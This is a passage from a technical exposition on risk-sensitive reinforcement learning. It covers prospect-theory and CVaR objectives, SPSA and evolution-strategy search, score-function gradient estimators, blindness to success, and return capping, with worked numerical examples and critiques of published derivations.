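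The weighting function in their example is instead concave for gains. This makes the CPT value a concave function of the distribution of returns, so every local maximum over the attainable distributions is global. With a known model and few possible running totals, a linear program can find the best randomised policy, much as it can for the variance. Tversky and Kahneman's curve is concave for small probabilities and convex for large ones, so neither the guarantee about local maxima nor the linear program applies to it.

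### What the agent has to remember

Without probability weighting, the CPT value is an expected utility, so it is enough for the agent to remember the running total. Lepel and Barakat cite a 2014 theorem by Nicole Bäuerle and Ulrich Rieder showing that the agent does not need to randomise either. *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends the approach to agents that see only part of the state. These agents have to track a joint probability distribution over the hidden part and the running total.

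With an exponential utility and no weighting, the agent does not even need the running total. Weighting removes this advantage, as a second example by Lepel and Barakat shows. The first reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The agent then chooses between a certain 1 and a gamble on 0 or 2 with equal probability. The utility is $1 - e^{-x/2}$, and the weighting function is the same as before. (Their proposition requires positive constants in the exponential utility, but this one has negative constants.)

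Without weighting, the agent always takes the certain 1. With weighting, the best Markov policy gambles with probability 0.4 and has a CPT value of about 0.616. A policy that remembers the first reward has a higher value, about 0.625. It takes the certain 1 after a 0 and gambles with probability 0.4 after a 1. Gambling after a 1 can lead to a total of 3, the best possible outcome, and this policy reaches it in exactly 10% of episodes. Gambling after a 0 can lead to at most 2, which the agent often reaches anyway.

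As with the variance, the running total of rewards is enough memory for an agent that can randomise, because it can reproduce the return distribution of any history-dependent policy. But the agent cannot find the right action probabilities by working backwards, because the weight of each outcome depends on all the others.

### Planning without a recursion in a casino

In 2012 Nicholas Barberis used CPT to model a gambler who can bet 1 on a fair coin up to $T$ times and decides when to leave. He solved the problem for $T = 5$ by checking all $2^{15}$ deterministic Markov strategies. The number of strategies grows exponentially with $T^2$. Hu, Obłój and Zhou (2021), in *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!*, repeated this search on a desktop computer. The search took 39 seconds for five bets and 27 hours for seven, and they estimated 300 days for eight.

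Hu and colleagues avoid the enumeration by searching over distributions of the final gain or loss instead of over strategies. They derive exact conditions for when some rule for leaving can produce a given distribution, and the number of conditions grows only in proportion to $T$. A general-purpose solver then finds a distribution with a high CPT value, and a formula converts it into a strategy. This took about six minutes for eight bets and about seven hours for fifty.

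Under this strategy, the gambler tosses a coin at some points. *Path-Dependent and Randomized Strategies in Barberis' Casino Gambling Model* attributes the benefit of randomising to the same property of CPT that rules out the outer search. With five bets, the strategy is only slightly better than Barberis's. If they can toss a coin, some gamblers will enter for a single bet when they would otherwise enter only if they could play many rounds.

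The best plan at the start is typically to keep playing after gains and stop after losses. A gambler who solves the problem again after every bet does the reverse. In tests with up to 20 bets, such gamblers, if they entered at all, stopped after gains but never while losing. Re-optimising the CPT value at each step therefore does not carry out the original plan.

*Optimal exit strategies of CPT gamblers in unfair gambles* (Hu and Zhou, 2026) extends the approach to bets with odds against the gambler and no time limit. Both methods use the structure of the problem instead of a Bellman equation, but they require the odds to be known. Prashanth and colleagues do not assume known odds and estimate the CPT value from sampled returns.

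## Searching over policy parameters by simulation alone

Prashanth and colleagues optimise the CPT value using nothing but sampled returns because, they argue, it has no Bellman equation.

In black-box policy optimisation, the policy has $d$ parameters, written $\theta$. The agent runs episodes with chosen parameters, estimates the objective from their returns, changes the parameters, and repeats. The University of Washington lecture notes *Black-Box Policy Optimization* use Tetris as an example. The policy scores each placement of a piece by a weighted sum of features, such as the number of holes and the height of the pile, and picks the placement with the lowest score. The parameters are the weights in this sum. Black-box policy optimisation is a zeroth-order method because it uses only noisy values of the objective and no derivatives.

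### A gradient from two evaluations

Write $J(\theta)$ for the objective. The obvious way to estimate its gradient is to raise and lower one parameter at a time by a small amount $\delta$ and compare the results, which takes $2d$ evaluations for every update. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which James Spall published in 1992, takes only two, like the variance method of Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh:

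1. Toss a fair coin for each parameter to get a list $\Delta$ of entries $+1$ and $-1$.
2. Run a batch of episodes at $\theta + \delta\Delta$ and another at $\theta - \delta\Delta$, and estimate the objective for each, written $\hat J$.
3. Estimate the slope for each parameter $i$ as
$$\hat g_i = \frac{\hat J(\theta+\delta\Delta) - \hat J(\theta-\delta\Delta)}{2\delta\,\Delta_i}.$$
4. Add a small multiple of $\hat g$ to $\theta$. If this takes a parameter outside its permitted range, move it back to the edge.

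The numerator is the same for every parameter, so the estimates differ only in sign. To see why this works, suppose that $J$ is linear with gradient $g$ and that the evaluations have no noise. Then

$$\hat g_i = g_i + \sum_{j \ne i} \Delta_i \Delta_j\, g_j .$$

Each product $\Delta_i\Delta_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so the unwanted terms average to zero. With two parameters and a gradient of $(3, 1)$, there are two possible estimates:

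| Coin tosses | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Both the same | $(4, 4)$ |
| Different | $(2, -2)$ |

Their average is $(3, 1)$. When $J$ is curved, the estimate is also biased, but Prashanth and Fu prove that the bias is at most proportional to $\delta^2$.

### What the two evaluations cost

Both estimates in the table miss the true gradient by $\sqrt{10}$, which is the length of the gradient itself. For a linear objective in $d$ parameters, the squared length of the estimate is $d(\Delta\cdot g)^2$, which averages to $d\lVert g\rVert^2$. Since the estimate is unbiased,

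$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g - g\rVert^2 = d\lVert g\rVert^2 - \lVert g\rVert^2 = (d-1)\lVert g\rVert^2 .$$

With 10,000 parameters, the noise is about 100 times as long as the gradient. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) derives a similar result for Gaussian perturbations, with a factor of $d+1$.

Averaging over $N$ independent lists of coin tosses divides the squared error by $N$. Reducing the error to the length of the gradient therefore takes $d-1$ lists, or $2(d-1)$ evaluations, which is almost as many as changing one parameter at a time requires.

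The agent can instead accept the noise and take smaller steps. Let $L$ be the largest curvature of $J$ in any direction. A step of size $a$ along the exact gradient improves $J$ by at least $a\lVert g\rVert^2 - \tfrac12 La^2\lVert g\rVert^2$. For SPSA the second term is $d$ times larger, because it depends on the squared length of the step. At the best step size, the guaranteed improvements are

$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{2L} \;\text{ with the exact gradient,} \qquad \frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{2Ld} \;\text{ on average with SPSA.}$$

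An SPSA update uses $1/d$ as many evaluations as one that changes each parameter in turn, but it guarantees only $1/d$ as much progress. *BOND* (2025) likewise estimates that matching methods that use derivatives takes about $d$ evaluations per update. These calculations assume the worst case, where the objective curves equally strongly in every direction. If it curves in only $k$ directions, roughly $k$ replaces $d$ in the second formula, since noise along a flat direction does no harm.

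Random returns add a second kind of noise. If each evaluation has variance $s^2$, the difference between two has variance $2s^2$, and dividing by $2\delta$ gives a slope estimate with variance $s^2/(2\delta^2)$ for each parameter. Suppose the agent estimates a mean from 100 episodes whose returns vary as much as in the coin example, so that $s$ is about 5.4. The standard deviation of each estimated slope is then about 38 with $\delta = 0.1$ and about 380 with $\delta = 0.01$. Shrinking $\delta$ to reduce the bias therefore requires many more episodes.

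If the simulator allows it, the agent can use the same random seed for both batches, so that much of the random variation cancels out. The University of Washington notes recommend this but warn that a search that always uses one seed can settle on parameters that work well only for that seed.

### Estimating the CPT value from a batch

One episode is enough for an unbiased estimate of the mean return. The CPT value depends on the whole distribution, so its estimator uses a batch of $m$ returns, sorted from the worst, $G_{(1)}$, to the best, $G_{(m)}$:

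$$\hat{\mathbb{C}} = \sum_{i=1}^m u^+(G_{(i)})\Big[w^+\big(\tfrac{m+1-i}{m}\big) - w^+\big(\tfrac{m-i}{m}\big)\Big] - \sum_{i=1}^m u^-(G_{(i)})\Big[w^-\big(\tfrac{i}{m}\big) - w^-\big(\tfrac{i-1}{m}\big)\Big].$$

This is the CPT value of a lottery that pays each observed return with probability $1/m$. Ten returns in the proportions of the coin example (two of −50, five of 10 and three of 100) give 2.4, the value calculated earlier. The formula is from Jie and colleagues. An earlier version by Prashanth and colleagues shifts the weights for gains by one place, so the best return gets no weight and the same ten returns give −1.0. The difference between the two versions disappears as the batch grows.

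The estimator is biased because it applies a curved function to a random frequency. Suppose a gain has probability 0.05, which Tversky and Kahneman's curve turns into a weight of 0.13. In a batch of one, the observed frequency is either 0 or 1, so the estimated weight averages only 0.05. In batches of ten, it averages 0.08. Averaging over many small batches cannot remove this error, so each batch has to be large.

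The number of episodes needed for an accurate estimate depends on the steepness of the weighting function. With $m$ episodes, the observed frequencies differ from the true probabilities by roughly $1/\sqrt m$. If the weighting function has bounded slope (is Lipschitz), the weights have errors of the same order, and an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, as it does for a mean. The weights for CVaR at level $\alpha$ have slope $1/\alpha$, so the bound on the number of episodes grows as $1/\alpha^2$.

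Tversky and Kahneman's curve is infinitely steep at 0 and 1, so it is not Lipschitz. It is Hölder continuous, a weaker condition under which a change of $x$ in the probability changes the weight by at most a constant times $x^h$, here with $h = 0.61$. The bound is then about $1/\varepsilon^{2/h}$ episodes, so halving the error takes nearly ten times as many episodes, compared with four times as many for a Lipschitz curve. Jie and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no estimator can do better for every Hölder weighting function.

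That lower bound is too pessimistic for the curve that researchers use, which is Tversky and Kahneman's. The proof relies on a weighting function that is infinitely steep at probability 0.5, where observed frequencies are least precise, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's curve is steepest near 0 and 1, where they are most precise. Near 0, the slope of the curve is roughly $p^{h-1}$ and the standard error of the frequency is about $\sqrt{p/m}$. Their product, $p^{h-1/2}/\sqrt m$, never exceeds $1/\sqrt m$ if $h$ is at least one half. With bounded utilities, the ordinary rate of $1/\varepsilon^2$ therefore applies to this curve too.

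### Growing batches and the guarantee

CPT-SPSA, the algorithm of Prashanth and colleagues, uses this estimator for both evaluations in SPSA. Dividing by $2\delta$ amplifies the estimator's bias as well as its noise. At update $n$, with batch size $m_n$ and perturbation $\delta_n$, the general bound on the resulting error in the gradient is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{m_n^{h/2}\,\delta_n},$$

and the convergence proof requires this to go to zero. It also requires the step sizes $a_n$ to have an infinite sum, so that the search can travel any distance, and the sum of $a_n^2/\delta_n^2$ to be finite, so that the noise averages out.

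The paper suggests steps proportional to $1/n$, batches that grow as $n^b$ and perturbations that shrink as $n^{-c}$. The error is then proportional to $n^{c - bh/2}$, which goes to zero only if $c < bh/2$. Both the preprint and the journal version have this inequality reversed. The condition on the noise also requires $c < 1/2$.

The experiments use $c = 0.101$, so with $h = 0.61$ the exponent $b$ must exceed 0.33. With $b = 0.35$ and an initial 100 episodes per evaluation, 500 updates use about 650,000 episodes, whereas constant batches would use 100,000.

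Under these conditions, and if the CPT value is a smooth function of the parameters, the algorithm converges to points where the gradient is zero, or to points on the edge of the permitted range where the gradient points outwards. The CPT value can have many local maxima, so the algorithm may stop below the highest one, and the theorem does not bound how far below.

### The traffic-signal experiment

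Prashanth and colleagues tested CPT-SPSA on simulated traffic lights. The policy takes as input the length of each queue and the time since each lane turned red. It chooses which lights to switch to green at random, with probabilities that depend on weighted features. The reference point for each route is its delay under lights with fixed timing, so a shorter delay counts as a gain and a longer one as a loss. The objective is the average CPT value over all routes, weighted by how many drivers use each.

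The experiments compared three versions of SPSA. One optimised the average delay, one used the CPT utilities without distorting probabilities, and one used the full CPT value. Each made 200 updates, using two 500-step simulations per update, and then ran 100 test simulations of 1,000 steps. Histograms of the test results show the highest CPT values for the full version, followed by the version with utilities only and then the version for average delay.

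Jie and colleagues repeated the experiment with 500 updates and simulations of 5,000 steps, on a network with one junction and 12 routes. They averaged the results over ten simulations.

| Objective during training | Average delay | CPT value |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay | 111.67 | 53.31 |
| CPT value | 116.21 | 59.91 |

Histograms of individual delays on one route show the source of the difference. Training on the average delay produces occasional very long waits, and the horizontal axis of its histogram runs to about 525, compared with about 155 for CPT training. The CPT policy avoids the worst delays but is 4% slower on average.

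Each policy does better on the objective it was trained for, so the search responds to the objective. The experiment is weaker evidence for the theory. The simulations had a fixed length, so the batches did not grow. Each simulation gave about 4,000 delays of drivers on the same roads, which are not the independent samples that the theory assumes. With the settings printed in the journal version, $\delta$ shrinks only from 1.9 to about 1.0 over the 500 updates, while the parameters must stay between 0.1 and 1.0. Every simulated policy would then lie outside the permitted range, and the difference between two of them would measure a broad trend instead of a local slope. Neither version compares the search with a method that uses the structure of the problem.

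### What the search ignores and what it gains

A black-box search reduces each episode to its return and ignores three kinds of information.

The first thing a black-box search ignores is which states the agent visited. In the example with two start states, it can use only the 100 episodes from the first start, so its standard error stays at 5.4 instead of falling to 1.9.

The search also makes no use of when rewards arrive. An action cannot affect earlier rewards, but the search evaluates it by the whole return. If each of 100 steps adds independent noise with variance 1, the search compares choices for the last action under noise with variance 100, although those choices can affect only the last reward.

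SPSA discards old episodes because each update needs new ones at new parameters. It also changes every parameter by the same amount, including those that matter only in states no episode reached.

The search works for any objective that the agent can estimate from a batch of returns. In Lepel and Barakat's one-step problem, where the outer search fails, SPSA can treat the probability of choosing action B as its single parameter. The slope of the CPT value is about 0.97 below 0.2 and −0.14 above it, so the updates move the probability towards the best value, 0.2, from both sides. The convergence theorem does not cover this case, because the slope jumps at the optimum.

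The search works even if the policy is not differentiable, as with the Tetris rule, which picks the lowest score. The agent does not have to see the full state, since the search never uses it. The number of states does not directly affect the amount of computation, and a good policy can be much simpler than a value function. The University of Washington notes give the example of a car that has to gather speed to climb a hill. It should reverse to a certain point and then drive forwards, which takes one number to describe, while the value function is complicated. Episodes can also run in parallel on many machines, which need to exchange little more than random seeds and scores.

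A policy found by simulation may still need memory of past rewards. In the variance example with a first reward of 0 or 10, the search can reach zero variance only if the policy receives the running total as an input.

### Cross-entropy search

The cross-entropy method draws candidate parameters from a probability distribution, often a Gaussian. It evaluates perhaps 100 candidates, refits the distribution to the best 1–5%, called the elite set, and repeats. A Gaussian's covariance matrix can capture that two parameters should change together, but it has about $d^2/2$ distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a few elite candidates when $d$ is large.

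With noisy evaluations, the method tends to select candidates that occasionally return a high value, even if their mean is low. Suppose candidate A always returns 10, while candidate B returns 100 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, so its mean is 5. If the method draws each candidate 50 times and runs one episode per draw, two or three of the B draws typically return 100. These fill an elite set of two, and the search moves to B. The University of Washington notes describe this as optimising quantiles instead of the mean. Because these are high quantiles, the search favours risk instead of avoiding it.

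Larger batches for each candidate remove the effect. Jie and colleagues use growing batches in a second algorithm, CPT-MPS, which also draws a fixed share of every generation from the initial distribution, so it never stops exploring. They prove that it converges to the global optimum, but they don't bound how long this takes, so the result does not conflict with the hardness results for planning. With ten parameters, about one in ten million uniformly random draws is close to the optimum on every parameter, where close means within 10% of that parameter's range. The traffic experiment did not include CPT-MPS.

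### Evolution strategies on large networks

An evolution strategy adds Gaussian noise to all the parameters at once, evaluates a population of such perturbed copies, and moves the parameters towards the copies that scored well:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + a\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^N Z_n\,\varepsilon_n .$$

Here $\varepsilon_n$ is the noise added to copy $n$, and $Z_n$ is its score minus the population's mean score, divided by the standard deviation. The method is close to SPSA with many directions per update. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million parameters.

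They tuned all the parameters of pretrained language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using a population of only 30. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They compared this with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods for language models, using the same number of training evaluations. The table shows accuracy in percent.

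| Model | Before tuning | PPO | GRPO (better of two versions) | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy beat its competitors on all seven models tested, even though it used the same settings for every model and the competitors were tuned separately on each.

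For a linear objective with 7 billion parameters and 30 directions, the noise in the estimated gradient would be about 15,000 times as long as the gradient. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the method may work anyway because pretrained models have a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that adjusting a few directions is enough to tune them. This fits the calculation above, in which noise along flat directions is harmless, but they leave the explanation to future work.

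Memory was another obstacle because each copy needs its own noise for every parameter. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, which builds the noise for each weight matrix from two thin random matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the thinnest version needs about 8,000 random numbers instead of 17 million. Copies can then share most of the computation, which raised throughput more than a hundredfold for large networks and populations. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) uses this approach to train networks whose units send all-or-nothing pulses, which ordinary differentiation cannot handle.

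Low-rank noise does not reduce the error that comes with high dimension. Kaya and Hashemi show that it increases the variance of the estimate by 0.098% for a matrix of this size. They also replaced EGGROLL's paired evaluations with one evaluation per direction, measured against the average score of the other copies. This halves the squared error for the same number of evaluations.

Halving the error in the gradient estimate barely changed the results. With equal numbers of evaluations, 13 of 14 comparisons on models of up to 14 billion parameters showed no clear difference. The gains came from using half as many evaluations per update and making more updates in the same time, which raised the largest model's accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 44.7% to 52.8%. Noise in the gradient apparently did not limit performance, which is expected if most directions are flat. The size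 of the perturbation mattered much more, and making it four times larger cut the average reward of the smaller models by 70–100%.

All these experiments start from pretrained models and maximise an average score. Qiu and colleagues also make each copy answer deterministically. But estimating a risk measure of a random return takes a batch of episodes for every copy. With 30 copies and 100 episodes for each, one update takes 3,000 episodes.

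## Gradients computed from sampled episodes

A score-function gradient uses the known probabilities with which the policy chose its actions, whereas a black-box search only perturbs the policy's parameters and compares returns. The gradient handles the same objectives as the search, including the CPT value, without a model of the environment.

### Why the unknown dynamics disappear

Let $h_t$ be whatever part of the history the policy uses at time $t$. Under a policy $\pi_\theta$, an episode $\tau$ has probability

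$$P_\theta(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\; p(r_{t+1}, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The terms for the environment do not contain $\theta$, so their derivatives are zero, and only the policy's terms remain:

$$S(\tau) = \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t).$$

This sum is the episode's score. Suppose that in the right state of the coin example the agent gambles with probability $p$ and otherwise takes a guaranteed 0. With $p$ as the only parameter, the score is $1/p$ if the agent gambles, $-1/(1-p)$ if it takes the 0, and 0 if the coin sends it left. The score does not depend on the gamble's probability of losing 50.

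Since $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$, the probability of a return $g$ has the gradient

$$\nabla P_\theta(G = g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{G = g\}\, S(\tau)\big].$$

A risk objective is a function $\Phi$ of these probabilities, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(G)\, S(\tau)\big], \qquad \varphi(g) = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial P(G=g)}.$$

The weight $\varphi(g)$ is the rate at which the objective changes as the return $g$ becomes more likely. Adding a constant to all the weights does not change the expected gradient, because the scores average to zero over all episodes.

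| Objective | Weight of an episode with return $g$ |
|---|---|
| Mean | $g$ |
| Expected utility $\mathbb{E}[f(G)]$ | $f(g)$ |
| Variance | $(g - \mathbb{E}[G])^2$ |
| CVaR at level $\alpha$ | $\min(g - \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha,\, 0)/\alpha$ |
| VaR at level $\alpha$, continuous returns | $-1/\rho$ if $g \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha$, otherwise 0, where $\rho$ is the density of returns at the VaR |

For the mean and for any expected utility, the weight is a fixed function, so a single episode gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. The other weights depend on the current distribution of returns, so the agent has to estimate them from a batch of episodes, and they change whenever the policy does.

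The noise in SPSA grows with the number of parameters, but the noise in a score-function gradient need not. For example, a softmax policy can have a separate parameter for each pair of state and action. Each decision then adds to the score a vector whose squared length averages less than 1, and the vectors from different decisions are uncorrelated. The squared length of the score therefore averages less than $T$, however many states the problem has.

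This derivation doesn't use the Markov property, so the environment's terms would vanish even if they depended on the whole history. The advantage over SPSA comes from knowing the policy. The Markov property allows further efficiency gains, for example by pooling all visits to a state.

### The CVaR gradient

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the formula for CVaR with continuous returns. Their estimator sorts the returns of $N$ episodes, takes the return at position $\alpha N$ from the bottom (rounded up) as the VaR, written $\hat v$, and computes

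$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min(G_i - \hat v,\, 0)\; S(\tau_i).$$

In the coin example at level 0.5, if the agent gambles half the time, the VaR is 10. The return −50 has probability 0.1, weight −120 and score 2. The return 0 has probability 0.25, weight −20 and score −2. All other episodes contribute nothing, so the gradient is $-24 + 10 = -14$. This is correct because the CVaR of a policy that gambles with probability $p$ is $-14p$.

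When estimating the gradient of the mean, the agent may subtract any constant from the returns, but for CVaR the constant has to be the VaR, because the scores do not average to zero over the worst episodes alone. In the example, they average −0.6 over the worst half, so weighting them by the returns themselves gives a gradient of −20 instead of −14. If every return were 100 lower, the correct gradient would still be −14, but this weighting would give +40 and teach the agent to gamble.

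Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2023) use this shortcut in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*. They rank the episodes in a batch and multiply each return by the slope of a weighting function at that rank. For CVaR the slope is $1/\alpha$ for the worst $\alpha$ fraction and 0 for the rest, which gives −20 in the example. They justify the shortcut by noting that one episode's return is independent of another episode's score, which is true, but the terms they drop also depend on how the two episodes rank against each other. For the same reason, subtracting a learned value estimate can introduce bias, contrary to their claim. In simulated robot tasks with obstacles, their pessimistic weights reduced costs and improved the total reward, so the heuristic can help even though it does not follow the gradient of the stated objective.

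The estimator of Tamar and colleagues is slightly biased because a quantile estimated from a batch is biased. The bias shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. To guarantee convergence to a local optimum, the batches must keep growing, but they can grow slowly. With steps of size $1/i$, $(\log i)^4$ episodes at update $i$ are enough. CPT-SPSA needs batches that grow much faster, as a power of $i$.

The method was tested on Tetris with a limit of 1,000 steps and extra points for clearing several lines at once. With 1,000 episodes per update, it learned a policy with a lower average score than a risk-neutral one but a higher CVaR at level 0.05. The two policies differed most in how they treated deep wells, which can bring a large reward when a piece fills them but make the pile dangerously high.

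At level 0.01 with 200 episodes, the estimated VaR is the second-worst return. That episode has zero weight, so only the worst of the 200 episodes determines the update. Importance sampling, which draws bad episodes more often and corrects for it by reweighting, made learning more than twice as fast in this setting.

### The CPT gradient

Lepel and Barakat derived the corresponding weight for the CPT value. For gains it is

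$$\varphi^+(g) = \int_0^{u^+(g)} w^{+\prime}\big(P(u^+(G) > z)\big)\,dz,$$

and the agent subtracts the same expression for losses. The integral runs from the reference point up to the utility of $g$. It multiplies each stretch by the slope of the weighting function at the probability of doing better than that point. Without distortion the slope is 1, and the weight is just the utility.

In their one-step problem, the best policy chooses action B with probability 0.2. If the agent chooses B with probability 0.1, the prize of 1.5 has probability 0.05, where the weighting function is steep, and an episode that wins it has weight 3.06. If the agent chooses B with probability 0.3, the prize has probability 0.15, and the weight of the same episode falls to 0.83. The resulting gradients, 0.97 and −0.14, match the slopes of the CPT value on either side of the optimum.

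The theorem implies the following estimator. Sort the utilities of the $m$ sampled gains, with losses counted as 0, so that $0 = u_{(0)} \le u_{(1)} \le \dots \le u_{(m)}$. If episode $l$ is in position $k_l$,

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{l=1}^{m} \hat\varphi_l\, S(\tau_l), \qquad \hat\varphi_l = \sum_{i=1}^{k_l} w^{+\prime}\Big(\frac{m-i+1}{m}\Big)\big(u_{(i)} - u_{(i-1)}\big),$$

again minus the matching term for losses. Each episode's score has its own weight.

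Lepel and Barakat's printed algorithm instead averages the scores of all $m$ episodes and then multiplies the average by a single weight. The average score tends to zero as $m$ grows, so the estimate does too, whatever the true gradient is. The printed formula for the weight also adds up the stretches above an episode's return instead of those below it. Their experiments did produce sensible policies, so the code presumably weights each episode separately.

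The proof of their sample bound uses the same faulty product, but a bound of the same form holds for the corrected estimator. The errors in the estimated weights shrink as $1/\sqrt m$ for all episodes at once, and an average of bounded vectors converges at the same rate. To estimate the gradient within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to have a number of episodes proportional to

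$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2d}{\delta},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters. With $\delta = 0.05$, going from a thousand parameters to a million raises this expression by about two thirds. The constant in front contains the square of the episode length and of the largest possible score of a single decision. For a neural network that score may itself grow with the size of the network, so the logarithm does not capture the whole cost of adding parameters.

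Lepel and Barakat also state that their estimator is unbiased and therefore needs no growing batches. It is biased, for the same reason as the batch estimate of the CPT value. In the one-step problem, a batch of nine episodes can never contain the prize with a frequency above 0 and below 10%, so the steep part of the weighting function never comes into play. At a probability of 0.1 for action B, the estimator above then averages −0.14, while the true gradient is 0.97. Their own test shows a bias as well. In 100 training runs for each batch size, small batches led to policies that chose B too often, and the error shrank roughly as one over the square root of the batch size. (The direction depends on how the estimator rounds the observed frequencies.)

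The convergence theory requires a weighting function whose slope changes smoothly, which excludes CVaR and the Tversky-Kahneman curve. The experiments used piecewise linear functions, which also fail this requirement.

To compare the method with CPT-SPSA, Lepel and Barakat used square grids with sides of 3, 5 and 9 cells. The agent starts in a corner and receives a negative reward for each step until it reaches the diagonal, where every cell gives the same average reward but with different risk. The policy has separate parameters for each cell, at most 36 in total on the smallest grid and 324 on the largest. Over ten runs, CPT-SPSA did worse as the grid grew, while the score-function method continued to perform well. They tuned the step sizes of both methods and emphasise the trend rather than the absolute scores. The noise calculation predicts this trend, although a problem with 324 parameters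 is still very small.

The agent can still get stuck in a local optimum with the better gradient. This sometimes happened with a strongly cautious weighting function in a simulated city where central roads are fast but prone to delays. Lepel and Barakat had to add a bonus for random behaviour and, on the larger map, start with some risk-neutral training.

### Credit for individual actions

When the objective is the mean return, the agent can weight each action by the rewards that came after it instead of the whole return. Given the history, $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ averages to zero over the policy's actions, so multiplying it by rewards already received adds only noise.

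Under a risk objective, the rewards earned before an action can affect that action's weight in the gradient. Suppose that the VaR is 10 and that the last reward will be 5 or −5. If the running total is 30, the episode stays above the VaR either way, and the last action has no effect on the CVaR gradient. If the running total is 0, the two rewards produce different weights. The standard estimators for CVaR and CPT therefore give every action in an episode the same weight, which depends on the whole return.

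The agent can still remove part of the noise. It may subtract any quantity that depends only on the history, including the weight function evaluated at the running total $Y_t$. Action $t$ then gets the weight

$$\varphi(G) - \varphi(Y_t),$$

which is the change that later rewards cause. Earlier rewards no longer add noise of their own, but they still determine how much later ones matter. A critic that predicts this difference therefore needs the running total as part of its input.

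### Flat tails and blindness to success

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) illustrates a further weakness of the CVaR gradient with a maze. The agent gains 16 for reaching the target and loses 1 for each step, up to a total of 32. The short path crosses a zone that has a guard in 20% of episodes, and the guard imposes a random penalty that averages 32. The short path has the highest mean return, while a longer path around the zone has the highest CVaR at level 0.05.

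An untrained agent often wanders without reaching either the guard or the target, and gets a return of exactly −32. In most updates, the worst 5% of episodes all had this return. The VaR was therefore also −32, so every weight was zero and the policy stopped changing. In some batches up to half of the episodes took the long path, but these were never among the worst 5%, so the agent learned nothing from them. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success.

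They also bound the probability of escaping. If the worst fraction $\beta$ of episodes all have the same return, and $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the probability that the gradient becomes non-zero within $n$ updates of $N$ episodes is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.25$ and 400 episodes per update, this probability is below one in ten million even after a million updates. Larger batches reduce it further because they estimate the flat tail more accurately.

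Their first remedy lowers the risk level linearly from 1, where the objective is the mean, to $\alpha$ over the first 80% of the updates. Successful episodes therefore influence the policy early in training.

The second remedy changes which episodes the agent sees. A sampler controls the conditions of each episode, such as how often the guard is present and how much it charges. It fits its distribution to the conditions that occurred in the worst episodes, then draws 80% of the next batch from that distribution and 20% from the original one. Importance weights correct for the difference. This is the cross-entropy method again, applied to the environment instead of the policy's parameters. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling exactly from the worst $\alpha$ fraction would reduce the variance of the gradient to at most $\alpha$ times its original value, which makes up for the discarded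 episodes. A real sampler only approximates this exact sampling.

In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when it used both the schedule and the sampler. With the schedule alone, it learned the short path, because it was nearly risk-neutral when it discovered how to reach the goal. With the sampler alone, it remained blind to success.

In a second test, the agent followed an erratic driver who braked hard in about 4% of episodes. At level 0.01, the combined method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the alternatives. An agent trained with the standard CVaR gradient had a worse CVaR than one that ignored risk.

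The sampler works only if the user can set the environment's conditions. Many simulators allow this, but black-box search requires less.

### Capping the return

Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, keep every episode and limit the return instead. CVaR has the form

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_y \Big\{\, y - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(y - G,\, 0)\big] \Big\},$$

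and for a fixed $y$ the expression in braces is a constant plus $\mathbb{E}[\min(G, y)]/\alpha$. The agent can therefore maximise the average of the capped return $\min(G, C)$. Mead and colleagues prove that if the cap $C$ equals the VaR of the best policy, any policy that maximises this average also maximises the CVaR.

The capped return splits into rewards for individual steps. Each step receives the change in the capped running total:

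$$\min(Y_{t+1}, C) - \min(Y_t, C).$$

With a cap of 10, rewards of 8, 5 and −6 give running totals of 8, 13 and 7, and adjusted rewards of 8, 2 and −3. Each action's weight can then leave out the adjusted rewards that came before the action, as it can when the objective is the mean. The policy takes the running total as an input, and an ordinary method such as PPO trains it.

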